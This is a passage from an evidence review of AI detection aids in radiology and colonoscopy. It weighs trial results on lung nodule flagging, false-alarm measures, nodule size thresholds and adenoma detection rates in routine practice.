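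Cancer was present on 39% of those scans, and false alarms had no consequences for patients. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of a different AI under ordinary conditions in Seoul. The trial included 911 people without symptoms who had chosen to have a low-dose CT as part of a health check in 2025. Ten thoracic radiologists read the scans, with the AI for 447 people and without it for 464. They reported only nodules of 4 mm or more.

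| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported nodule | 32.6% | 52.9% |
| Positive finding (Lung-RADS 3 or 4) | 10.3% | 16.9% |
| Recommendation for a follow-up CT | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Mean reading time | 172 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Lung cancer after about seven months | 0 | 0 |

With the AI, positive findings rose by a factor of 1.6 and follow-up recommendations doubled. For every 1,000 people, there were 66 more positive findings and 79 more recommendations for another scan. Counting only cancers diagnosed so far, all the additional positive findings were false alarms, and specificity fell from 89.7% to 83.1%. The follow-up rules may explain why specificity fell here but not in the reader study. Under Lung-RADS, a solid nodule of 6 mm on a first scan is positive whether or not it looks dangerous, so a radiologist who finds more nodules will usually report more positive scans.

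Seven months is too short to show that the extra findings were useless, since a small cancer may grow slowly. The trial was also small, so even with no cancers among 447 people, the true rate could be as high as about seven per 1,000. The results also don't show how many of the extra nodules were real, because a higher reporting rate can include false alarms. The AI also measured nodules, so some of the increase in positive findings may have come from larger measurements. AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* reports that the researchers questioned how many follow-up resources such a tool would use where lung cancer is rare.

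Another Seoul team compared three uses of AI on screening scans from 366 people. The AI selected the scans a radiologist needed to read, assisted the radiologist, or acted as a backup. AuntMinnie's *How can AI best help in LDCT lung cancer screening?* reports that only selecting scans had a higher net benefit than reading without AI. Net benefit is the credit for correct detections minus a penalty for false alarms. *What is the Best Use of AI in CT Lung Cancer Screening?* (Hall, 2025) adds that selecting scans cut reading time by 12% and slightly reduced recalls. Selecting scans can also prevent some false alarms by radiologists, because they never see the scans the AI clears, whereas a backup can only add flags.

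Software that examines every chest CT in a hospital can produce many flags. *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) describes the PINPOINT pilot, in which six hospitals in the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and Portugal used an AI as a concurrent reader on 114,644 scans from 65,344 patients. Most of the patients were scanned for reasons unrelated to nodules. The software flagged abnormalities in 40,954 patients (62.7%). Radiologists referred 619 patients to an online clinic that tracked their follow-up, and ten of these turned out to have lung cancer, all at an early stage.

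That is one referral for every 66 patients with a flag, and one known cancer for about every 4,100. The true yield was probably higher, because hospitals used the online clinic inconsistently and some patients who needed follow-up never entered it. The pilot also had no comparison group, so radiologists might have found some of the ten cancers without the AI. Every hospital kept the software running throughout, but that does not show how carefully radiologists were checking the flags by the end.

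### Chest X-rays at screening prevalence

A chest X-ray compresses the whole chest into one image, so a reader can't scroll through it to follow a vessel. Ribs, collarbones and vessels overlap the lungs, and a nodule may lie behind any of them. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models from one company on images from a Japanese screening programme in which two doctors read each X-ray.

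On 1,847 examinations that the programme had referred for suspected cancer, the first doctors had found 59.3% of the abnormalities, while the models found 62.5% to 77.3%. On 5,784 normal examinations, the models raised 0.065 to 0.147 false alarms per examination, compared with 0.002 for the first doctors.

The human false-alarm figure is too low for a fair comparison. The researchers took the normal examinations from those that the doctors had already judged to be normal, which excluded almost every human false alarm. The doctors could also consult earlier X-rays for 84% of all examinations in the programme, while the models could not. Earlier X-rays make it easy to dismiss an old scar that has not changed for years.

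The models' own false-alarm rates are more informative. The programme referred 2,882 of 320,329 examinations for suspected cancer, or about nine per 1,000. If the measured rates apply to the whole programme, 1,000 examinations would produce these results:

| Model | Suspicious examinations found, out of 9 | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.9 | 80 | 7% |
| B, retrained to reduce false alarms | 5.6 | 64 | 8% |
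| C, trained to find more kinds of abnormality | 7.0 | 146 | 5% |

Per 1,000 examinations, model C would find about 1.3 more suspicious ones than model B but raise 82 more false alarms. Over the whole programme, even model B would raise about 21,000 false alarms, seven times the number of referrals the doctors made. In the table, a flag counts as correct if it matches a doctor's suspicion, so a much smaller share of flags would lead to a cancer diagnosis.

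Doctors can stop most of these false alarms before they reach patients. In a study of 494,688 routine X-rays at 41 hospitals in Central and Eastern Europe, radiologists and an external panel reviewed an AI's flags and chose 4,288 examinations for follow-up. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that 209 of these, about one in 20, led to a new cancer diagnosis. The study had no group without AI, so it does not show how many of the cancers the hospitals would have found anyway. The presenter was the chief technology officer of Carebot, which sells AI for radiology.

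Stronger evidence comes from a randomized trial of screening X-rays. AJMC's *Randomized Prospective Trial Suggests AI Improves Lung Cancer Screening* (2023) reports that experienced radiologists found more nodules that needed action with AI, without more false positives. The radiologists seem to have filtered the AI's flags well. They had far fewer nodules to consider than radiologists in the CT studies, because X-rays rarely show nodules of only a few millimetres.

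### Follow-up rules for nodules under 6 mm

Current guidelines usually recommend no special follow-up for a solid nodule under 6 mm. If a scan done for another reason shows one in a high-risk patient, the Fleischner guidelines make another scan after 12 months optional. In screening programmes that use Lung-RADS, a person with a nodule this small returns for the usual scan a year later, while a person with one of 6 mm to just under 8 mm has a scan after six months.

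Lung-RADS is stricter about new or growing nodules, so the history of a 5 mm nodule can matter more than its size. A new solid nodule of 4 mm or more needs a six-month follow-up, and growth of more than 1.5 mm within a year raises concern at any size.

*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2026) used a 6 mm nodule size limit for follow-up in 990 women who smoked or had recently stopped. On the first scan, 783 women had nothing that needed follow-up, 152 had a nodule of 6 mm to just under 8 mm, and 55 had a larger one. Of the 148 women in the middle group who had a repeat scan, eight had a nodule that had grown to 8 mm or more. The pilot found 15 lung cancers, measuring 9 to 45 mm, and 13 of them were at the earliest stage.

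An AI correctly classified 86% of the findings of 6 mm or more and missed none of the cancers that doctors treated during the study. The test somewhat favored the AI, because both radiologists could see its report as they read. They were therefore more likely to miss a nodule that the AI had missed, which would leave it out of the reference standard. The pilot also did not invite women back for annual scans, so its results don't cover what later happened to nodules under 6 mm.

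How closely to watch small nodules remains uncertain. The Watch the Spot trial compared more and less intensive follow-up for nodules up to 15 mm in 34,686 people, according to *Baseline Characteristics of Participants and Pulmonary Nodules in the Watch the Spot Trial*. Most of the nodules measured 5 to 7 mm, a doctor told ReachMD. *Less intensive follow-up of small pulmonary nodules does not significantly increase risk* (Ryu, 2026) summarizes what appears to be the same trial. Fewer or later scans did not significantly increase the risk of lung cancer, meaning the difference could be due to chance. However, the trial did not show noninferiority, because it could not rule out a harm larger than the limit set in advance.

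### Raising the minimum size for flags

A department can reduce the number of alarms by hiding flags on nodules below a chosen size. The example below covers 1,000 screening scans. Its figures are invented, except that the numbers of nodules of 6 mm or more are close to those in Stockholm. In this example, the AI second reader flags 80% of the nodules the radiologist missed.

| Size | Nodules | Missed by the radiologist | Missed nodules that the AI flags | False alarms |
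|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to under 4 mm | 250 | 150 | 120 | 500 |
| 4 to under 6 mm | 250 | 100 | 80 | 300 |
| 6 to under 8 mm | 150 | 30 | 24 | 130 |
| 8 mm or more | 50 | 5 | 4 | 70 |

If a useful flag is one on a missed nodule of at least 6 mm, and the radiologist accepts every correct flag, the minimum size has these effects:

| Minimum size for a flag | Flags to check | Useful flags | Flags per useful one | Final sensitivity, all nodules | Final sensitivity, 6 mm or more |
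|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 1,228 | 28 | 44 | 92% | 96.5% |
| 4 mm | 608 | 28 | 22 | 75% | 96.5% |
| 6 mm | 228 | 28 | 8 | 63% | 96.5% |
| 8 mm | 74 | 4 | 19 | 60% | 84.5% |

Raising the minimum nodule size from 3 to 6 mm removes 800 false alarms and 200 correct flags on nodules that need no special follow-up, but no useful flags. At ten seconds a flag, the radiologist's checking time falls from about three hours and 25 minutes to 38 minutes. Sensitivity for all nodules also drops from 92% to 63%, so a study that reported only overall sensitivity would make the better 6 mm setting look much worse. Raising the minimum to 8 mm saves another 26 minutes but loses 24 of the 28 useful flags.

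These results assume that the software measures every nodule correctly. If it measured one in six of the 6 to 8 mm nodules as smaller than 6 mm, a 6 mm minimum would hide four useful flags. A 5 mm minimum would leave some margin for error but produce more flags to check. Measurements can also vary with how the scan is displayed, and Singh and colleagues found that none of their seven studies specified which display was used to measure the nodules.

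A department can also raise the level of evidence the AI needs to flag a nodule of any size. *False-Positive–Constrained Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Lung Nodule Detection* (Artal, Alore and Sinner, 2026), a poster from the imaging company RadNet, reports one system's sensitivity as 86.8% at 0.5 false alarms per scan, 91.7% at one, 94.9% at two and 98.4% at about 9.6. If 1,000 scans contained 200 target nodules, going from 0.5 to one false alarm per scan would add about 50 false alarms for each extra nodule found, the next step about 160, and the last about 1,100. Unlike a size limit, a stricter evidence threshold can hide a faint 9 mm cancer while still showing an obvious 3 mm nodule. The two controls work best together, with the size limit removing findings that would not change a patient's care and the evidence threshold limiting false alarms among the rest.

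### The case for flagging tiny nodules, and the case against

Some tiny nodules are early cancers, and recording their size makes growth easier to recognize. A 5 mm cancer that doubles in volume every 200 days will be about 7.6 mm across after a year. A record also helps with harmless nodules. If a radiologist overlooks a stable 5 mm nodule on the first scan and notices it on the second, the nodule may seem new, and the patient may have an unnecessary scan six months later.

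However, the first scan remains in the archive, so a radiologist who finds a nodule on the second scan can check the first or have software search it. Software could also record the position and size of every tiny nodule without displaying a flag, then alert the radiologist only if one grows. This would preserve most of the benefit for people who return for regular scans. It would not help people who were scanned for another reason and have no further scan planned, so an immediate flag is more valuable for them.

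Small lung cancers can often be treated successfully. Gounder cites two trials in which 79% to 94% of patients were alive five years after surgery for lung cancers up to 2 cm. But most cancers in that range are well above 6 mm, so these results do not show that finding one at 5 mm rather than 8 mm would improve survival. The number of extra cancers AI might find also seems modest. *Artificial Intelligence in Low-Dose Computed Tomography Lung Cancer Screening*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate that AI would find 150 to 750 more cancers per million people screened, or fewer than one per 1,000, with somewhat lower specificity and more follow-up scans.

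Waiting appears fairly safe for ground-glass nodules. *Clinical Outcomes of Ground-Glass Nodules Detected in a CT Lung Cancer Screening Program* (Hammer and Schulz, 2026) found that 66 of the 70 cancers that arose from a patient's main ground-glass nodule were still at stage 0 or I at diagnosis. All ten deaths from lung cancer came from solid nodules elsewhere in the lungs. *Pulmonary Subsolid Nodules* reports that patients with nodules up to 2 cm and little or no solid tissue did as well over five years under observation as after immediate surgery. An urgent flag on a 5 mm ground-glass nodule could therefore lead to unnecessary treatment or distract the radiologist from a more dangerous solid nodule.

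Extra follow-up can cause harm. Singh and colleagues cite an American screening study in which 7% of people with a false-positive CT went on to have an invasive procedure. In Stockholm, surgeons removed a lobe of one woman's lung because of what turned out to be scar tissue. Clinics already struggle to follow up positive findings. I.M. Matters' *Diagnostic follow-up after positive lung cancer screening often falls short* (2025) reports that among 64,555 older Americans with a first positive screening scan, 59.7% received the recommended follow-up and 32.3% received less. Following up more 4 mm nodules could leave fewer appointments for patients with 10 mm nodules.

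On balance, the evidence favours hiding most flags below about 5 or 6 mm on a first screening scan, with exceptions for nodules that are new or growing. Size is a crude guide to cancer risk, and software may eventually replace it with a direct estimate. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a deep-learning model that classed 68.1% of benign nodules as low risk, compared with 47.4% for an existing risk calculator, when both were set to catch every cancer diagnosed within a year. The model also outperformed the calculator when the cancers and benign nodules were the same size, so it was using more than size. But a threshold that catches every cancer in one set of patients may miss some in another, and the researchers want prospective tests before clinics rely on the model.

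## Polyp detection in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the camera back. The main targets are adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer, and the endoscopist can usually remove them on the spot. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions* (Spada, Cesaro and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, GI Genius, which also beeps. Because the boxes appear during the endoscopist's first look, the software is a concurrent reader, although doctors often call it a second pair of eyes.

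Endoscopists miss about a quarter of adenomas. Some never come into view because they sit behind a fold or under stool. Others appear on the screen but the endoscopist doesn't notice them, and an AI that draws boxes around suspected polyps can help only with these.

A single colonoscopy cannot show how many adenomas the endoscopist missed, so researchers rarely measure sensitivity directly. They usually report the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, and the ADR does not measure false alarms. Many studies therefore also report the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and how often the endoscopist removed harmless tissue.

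### Counting false alarms

Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, found that clinical trials reported 0.07 to 0.2 false alarms per colonoscopy, while studies that reviewed recordings afterwards reported 26 or 27. One of these studies used recordings from one of the trials. Some of the trials counted a false alarm only if the box drawn by the software followed a spot continuously, but the video studies counted every false box, however brief. About 91% of the false boxes lasted less than half a second.

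Test results in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) show how much the definition matters. The researchers ran two systems, A and B, on 50 minutes of polyp-free video at about 30 frames per second. The figures per colonoscopy below scale these results to a 7.6-minute inspection, the average with AI in their study.

| Measure of false alarms | System A | System B | A divided by B |
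|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frames with a false box | 3.2% | 0.6% | 5.3 |
| False boxes per minute | 3.28 | 1.24 | 2.6 |
| False boxes per colonoscopy | 25 | 9 | 2.6 |
| Lasting more than 0.1 seconds, per colonoscopy | 22 | 3 | 6.8 |
| Lasting more than 1 second, per colonoscopy | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Lasting more than 2 seconds, per colonoscopy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 |

Depending on the measure, a manufacturer could truthfully report that system A raises 25 false alarms per colonoscopy or one every three colonoscopies. Some studies report the share of flagged objects that are not polyps, which reached 60% in one study with varied bowel preparation.

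Adenomas are common among people who have a colonoscopy, but almost all of the bowel lining is normal, so most of the boxes the AI draws are wrong. Hsieh and colleagues cite an analysis in which false boxes outnumbered correct ones by 25 to one, a PPV of about 4%. Endoscopists dismissed 94% of the false boxes at once, and examining the rest took only about 1% of the withdrawal time. Colonoscopies with more false boxes took longer, but a dirty bowel could cause both the false boxes and the extra time.

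Developers can cut false alarms by raising the confidence threshold. When one team raised it from 10% to 30%, false alarms fell from 7.8% to 2.7% of frames, and sensitivity fell from 94% to 88%. Those rates give a d' of about 3.0 at the 10% threshold and 3.1 at 30%, so the system stayed on nearly the same ROC curve. Developers can also show a box only after a detection has lasted for a set time. This removes many brief false alarms but also delays correct boxes, and Hsieh and colleagues point out that the polyps endoscopists miss tend to be on screen only briefly.

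Endoscopists also raise false alarms. In *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI and seven experienced endoscopists on 464 still images. Half of the images showed a polyp, on average 4 to 5 mm across. The AI had 90.1% sensitivity and 86.6% specificity, compared with 87.6% and 85.4% for the endoscopists. Lei and colleagues argue that endoscopists hardly notice their own false alarms because looking closer at a suspicious fold is part of the search, whereas the AI draws the same box around an obvious polyp and a doubtful shadow. Because the images were still, the experiment did not test how distracting flickering boxes are during a live procedure.

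### The Seoul comparison

Chung and colleagues then compared the two systems in daily use at a health-check centre of Seoul National University Hospital. From November 2021 to October 2022, eight endoscopists examined 3,047 people aged 45 or over who came for screening or surveillance after earlier polyps. Each endoscopist had already done more than 50 colonoscopies with AI over two months, so the boxes were not new to them.

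The researchers did not randomize the patients. Six of the centre's 12 endoscopy rooms had AI, and a patient's group depended on the room. The endoscopists rotated between rooms on their usual schedule and worked about equally often with and without AI. Chung and colleagues do not explain how they divided patients in the AI rooms between systems A and B, or whether the centre used both systems at the same time. The three groups were similar in age, sex and bowel cleanliness.

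| Result | No AI | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,591 | 763 | 693 |
| ADR | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| ADR, stronger endoscopists | 48.7% | 44.5% | 52.2% |
| ADR, weaker endoscopists | 38.2% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| Only harmless tissue removed, among patients with a removal | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |
| Average inspection time | 7.1 minutes | 7.6 minutes | 7.6 minutes |

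After adjustment for age, sex and inspection time, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) with system B was 1.11 times the rate without AI (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.22). System A, the noisier of the two, brought no detectable gain, with an ADR 0.95 times the rate without AI (0.86 to 1.04). The ADR with system B was 1.17 times the ADR with system A (1.05 to 1.30).

System B's benefit came mainly from detecting more small adenomas. For those under 10 mm, its detection rate was 1.10 times the rate without AI (1.01 to 1.21) and 1.16 times the rate with system A (1.04 to 1.30). Its estimated advantage was even greater for adenomas of 10 mm or more, but these were too rare for a reliable comparison. System B also helped detect flat adenomas and those in the first half of the bowel, which endoscopists often miss.

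Chung and colleagues classed endoscopists as stronger if their ADR was above 40%. System B raised the weaker group's ADR by a factor of 1.22 (1.02 to 1.45), but the stronger group's change, a factor of 1.04 (0.94 to 1.16), was not significant. The intervals overlap substantially, and with only eight endoscopists, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

System A also led to more unnecessary removals. Among patients who had tissue removed, the share whose tissue contained nothing clinically important was 1.26 times as high as without AI (1.06 to 1.49). The increase was concentrated among patients of the stronger endoscopists, where the share rose from 22.6% to 30.1%. Chung and colleagues suggest that careful endoscopists may feel obliged to act on more alerts.

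### Alert fatigue or a different kind of software?

*The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy*, the Seoul team's post about the study, attributes system A's poor results to alarm fatigue, stating that frequent false alarms reduced attention to important alerts. The study did not measure attention. It did not record which boxes endoscopists examined or ignored, or compare their responses early and late in the year.

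The results also fit alert fatigue only in part. If endoscopists had learned to ignore system A, their results should have resembled those without AI. The ADR was similar, but they more often performed colonoscopies in which they removed only harmless tissue, which suggests that they were still acting on the boxes. They also found slightly more adenomas per colonoscopy, though this could be due to chance. Finding adenomas in fewer patients and making more needless removals suggests distraction or poorer discrimination more than a weaker response to alerts. The evidence from removals is also limited, because the average number of harmless lesions removed per colonoscopy barely differed, at 0.50 without AI, 0.54 with system A and 0.53 with system B.

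Besides producing different numbers of false alarms, the two systems differed in training data and speed. Both used the same type of neural network, but the developers trained system A on 197,673 images of 3,121 polyps and system B on 66,397 images of 8,756 polyps, using only sharp images for system B. System B's developers also added a filter that smooths detections from frame to frame. The filter may explain why system B took about one second to box a polyp, compared with half a second for system A.

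The two systems may also not be equally sensitive. Each detected all 80 polyps in the test videos, but with so few polyps, the true sensitivity of either could be as low as about 95%. A polyp counted as detected if the system drew a box around it in more than a fifth of the frames showing it. Endoscopists had presumably already found the test polyps, so the test may not show how well the systems detect the faint polyps that endoscopists overlook. System B may have been better at detecting those.

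How long the false boxes stayed on screen may matter more than how many there were. Chung and colleagues estimate that a person needs 0.1 to 0.15 seconds to notice a box. Two-thirds of system B's false boxes disappeared within 0.1 seconds. Most of system A's lasted between 0.1 and 1 second, long enough to notice but often too short to examine properly. In the test videos, system A produced 117 boxes of this length and system B produced 11. The researchers think this difference may have been critical, but acknowledge that they did not design the study to test it.

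Differences between rooms or periods could also have contributed, because of the way patients entered the groups. Average inspection time was the same with both systems, so longer inspection cannot explain the gap between them. The study is reasonable evidence that system B was the better product, but weaker evidence that false alarms were the reason. A more direct test would randomize patients to the same software with its brief boxes shown or hidden, and record what endoscopists did after each box.

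### Randomized trials

By 2024, researchers had published 44 randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy. Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, report a pooled adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. The share of patients found to have an advanced lesion, which is more likely to become cancer, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%, while the share with a non-neoplastic polyp, which is not precancerous, rose from 28.8% to 34.0%. Inside Precision Medicine reports that with AI, endoscopists found two more adenomas per ten colonoscopies and removed nearly two more non-neoplastic polyps.

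In six trials that measured misses, endoscopists missed 35% of adenomas without AI and 16% with it. The adenoma detection rate changes less because many patients with a missed adenoma have another that the endoscopist finds.

Most of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny. Spada and colleagues randomized patients in an Italian screening programme who had tested positive for blood in their stool, and analysed 1,009 of them. The ADR rose from 59.8% to 67.6% with AI, but the share of patients with an advanced adenoma hardly changed (20.5% versus 21.3%). Endoscopists found 922 adenomas with AI and 675 without it, in groups of almost equal size. Of the 247 additional adenomas, 238 were smaller than 5 mm.

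*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 1,356 people in Taiwan. Detection rose significantly only in the exploratory subgroup with a positive stool test, and diminutive adenomas accounted for the rise. A Taiwanese news article on the trial, *多花不到1分鐘！台大證實「AI輔助大腸鏡」提升腺瘤偵測率* (趙, 2026), puts that subgroup's adenoma detection rate at about 65% with AI and 57% without it. Less experienced doctors improved most, from about 48% to 58%.

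Several recent trials found no gain in ADR:

| Trial | Patients analysed | ADR with AI | ADR without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hospitals in Europe and Canada | 497 | 38.4% | 37.7% |
| German private practices | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Trial with a high ADR in both groups | 1,373 | 54.7% | 53.9% |

The figures come from *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* and the conference abstracts *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, in that order. Experienced endoscopists performed the colonoscopies in the first two trials. In the third, AI did help endoscopists find more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer, unless they had already done at least 10,000 colonoscopies. *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*, from GI & Hepatology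 News, describes another trial without a significant gain, at expert centres treating people with a high inherited risk of bowel cancer.

### Routine use at Stanford and in Melbourne

Studies of ordinary practice had already raised doubts. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of AI in Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit for three months in 2022. Small signs on the monitors reminded endoscopists about the AI, but each decided whether to switch it on, and they did so in 97% of eligible colonoscopies. The team compared 619 screening and surveillance colonoscopies from those months with 619 earlier ones, matched by endoscopist, and used Stanford's other units as controls.

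The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 41.8% before the AI was introduced and 40.1% with it. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.89 to 0.78. Both declines could be due to chance, and weaker endoscopists did not clearly benefit. Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that some endoscopists may have dismissed boxes the AI had drawn correctly, or dismissed suspicious spots because the AI had not boxed them. They were most concerned that endoscopists might unconsciously have exposed the bowel lining less thoroughly because they trusted the AI to catch what they missed. The AI cannot compensate for that, since it analyses only what the camera shows.

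Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, studied seven endoscopists at a Melbourne hospital where using AI was also voluntary. Among four who used it in most but not all procedures, the ADR rose from 29.0% to 41.9%. Among two who always used it, the ADR fell from 64.2% to 58.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, these two found more than twice as many adenomas per patient (2.08, up from 0.90), an increase the ADR does not measure.

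These results have several weaknesses. Nurses estimated from memory how often each endoscopist used the AI, and after it was introduced, patients were older and procedures took longer. When Rao and colleagues excluded colonoscopies done to investigate symptoms or other problems, the increase among the four part-time users shrank to three percentage points (47.0% to 50.0%) and was no longer statistically significant.

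### The veterans' study

The largest test of routine use took place in the US Veterans Health Administration. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a cluster-randomized study, which randomized facilities rather than patients. Between October 2022 and February 2023, 42 randomly selected facilities received the AI system GI Genius. The researchers assigned each of 97 other facilities a random date so that they could make the same before-and-after comparison there.

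| | Facilities with AI | Control facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 269 | 547 |
| Colonoscopies before | 71,594 | 151,792 |
| Colonoscopies after | 35,399 | 75,415 |
| ADR before | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| ADR after | 54.9% | 51.1% |

The ADR rose by 4.2 percentage points at facilities with AI and fell by 0.7 points at the others, a difference of 4.9 points. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.22 times as high with AI available (1.15 to 1.28). The benefit did not depend on an endoscopist's earlier performance. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that this was a surprise, and that even endoscopists who began with an ADR above 65% improved (*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*).

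Among endoscopists with an initial ADR below 40%, 55% reached that benchmark after their facilities introduced AI, compared with 20% at control facilities without it. Some low scores are partly due to chance and will rise on their own, so a study without controls would have overstated the AI's effect.

Detection rose without a matching rise in how often endoscopists sampled non-neoplastic tissue or, in the colonoscopies with timing data, in withdrawal time. In signal detection terms, this suggests better discrimination rather than a more lenient criterion. The AI may still have raised many false alarms, because a box that the endoscopist dismisses leaves no tissue sample. The researchers surveyed 124 endoscopists, and half thought the AI raised too many false alarms. Nearly 78% still liked using it, and about three-quarters used it in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance procedures.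 Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, adds that 40% noticed no effect on their own ADR. An individual endoscopist would find it hard to notice five more patients with adenomas in every hundred.

The study had no data on polyp size or on whether an endoscopist used the AI in a given procedure. It found no significant difference in detection of cancers or, after adjustment, of sessile serrated lesions. The gain of 4.9 points is an average over the whole period after installation, so it cannot show whether the benefit grew or faded.

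### Why the studies disagree

Endoscopists in a trial know whether the AI is on because they have to respond to its boxes. They may inspect the bowel more carefully when testing a new device, and Ladabaum and colleagues suspect that this inflated the trial results. This extra care may partly explain why the gain was eight points in the pooled trials but about five among the veterans. But it cannot explain why only some trials found a gain, since endoscopists in the others also knew when they were using AI.

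Voluntary use doesn't explain the Stanford result either, because endoscopists there almost always switched the AI on, but it could matter elsewhere. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists after a trial. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert, while those in mid-career had learned to ignore false ones. Most of those late in their careers found the boxes distracting and stopped using the AI, though several tried it again every few months. This resembles alert fatigue, but these endoscopists also thought the AI rarely showed them a polyp they had overlooked. If they were right, switching it off was sensible. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish differences between career stages, but larger studies could test for them.

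High baseline skill may explain some of the results, since AI can add less when an endoscopist already misses few adenomas. The earliest trials mostly took place in China, where ADRs were low, and Hsieh and colleagues cite a pooled rise from 25.2% to 36.6%. But the veterans' endoscopists already had an average ADR of about 50%, and those at every level improved. That evidence outweighs the subgroup results from Seoul and Melbourne, which come from eight and seven endoscopists, respectively.

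Detection rose in the veterans' study despite complaints about false alarms, so false alarms alone do not prevent a gain. But the Seoul results suggest that a system with many visible false boxes could still lose its benefit, so the choice of product matters. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 trials, estimated that ENDO-AID raised the ADR by 26%, CADEYE by 18% and GI Genius by 15%, although the margins of error overlap.

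The simplest explanation is that many of the studies were too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, a study needs about 1,560 patients in each group. The Stanford team had 619 in each period. Its adjusted odds ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.56, which includes the 1.22 from the veterans' study. The results of the three recent trials in the table are also compatible with a gain of that size. The evidence therefore fits a real benefit in routine use that is smaller than in the pooled trials and varies somewhat between products and clinics.

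### Unaided detection after exposure to AI

Regular use of AI might weaken an endoscopist's own ability to find polyps. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

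The drop is larger than the gain from AI in the veterans' study, but AI may not have caused all of it. The centres had no comparison group that never used AI, so other changes over those months could have affected detection. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier endoscopists may find fewer polyps. The ADR in the procedures with AI was 25.3%, also below the original rate, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less actively when the boxes were missing, and could perhaps reverse that habit quickly.

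esanum's *AI-supported detection systems in colonoscopies* argues that a loss of unaided skill matters even if the AI is always on, because AI cannot replace a thorough examination by an experienced clinician. The endoscopist still has to clean the lining, open the folds and judge whatever the AI marks. Dominitz compares the AI to a car's blind-spot indicator, which may make drivers dependent on it but also prevents accidents. If the analogy holds, it makes more sense to compare the total number of adenomas missed with and without AI than to look at unaided skill alone.

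Overall detection rose in the veterans' study despite any loss of skill, which is somewhat reassuring. The study could not measure unaided detection at the facilities with AI because there was no record of which procedures used the device. Trainees may be at greater risk than experienced endoscopists because they could learn to look for the AI's boxes instead of polyps. An editorial that Calafiore describes warns that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone switches it off.

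### The value of finding more tiny polyps

Three expert panels issued guidelines in 2025 and drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. An international panel convened by the *BMJ* suggested against routine use of AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) voted 13 to six to suggest using it for screening and surveillance. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation. Both the *BMJ* and ESGE recommendations were weak, meaning a well-informed patient could reasonably choose differently.

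None of the 44 trials measured whether AI prevented cancers or deaths, so the panels used a simulation of what would happen to patients over ten years. Bretthauer and colleagues give these results:

| Per 10,000 patients over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
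| People who need follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

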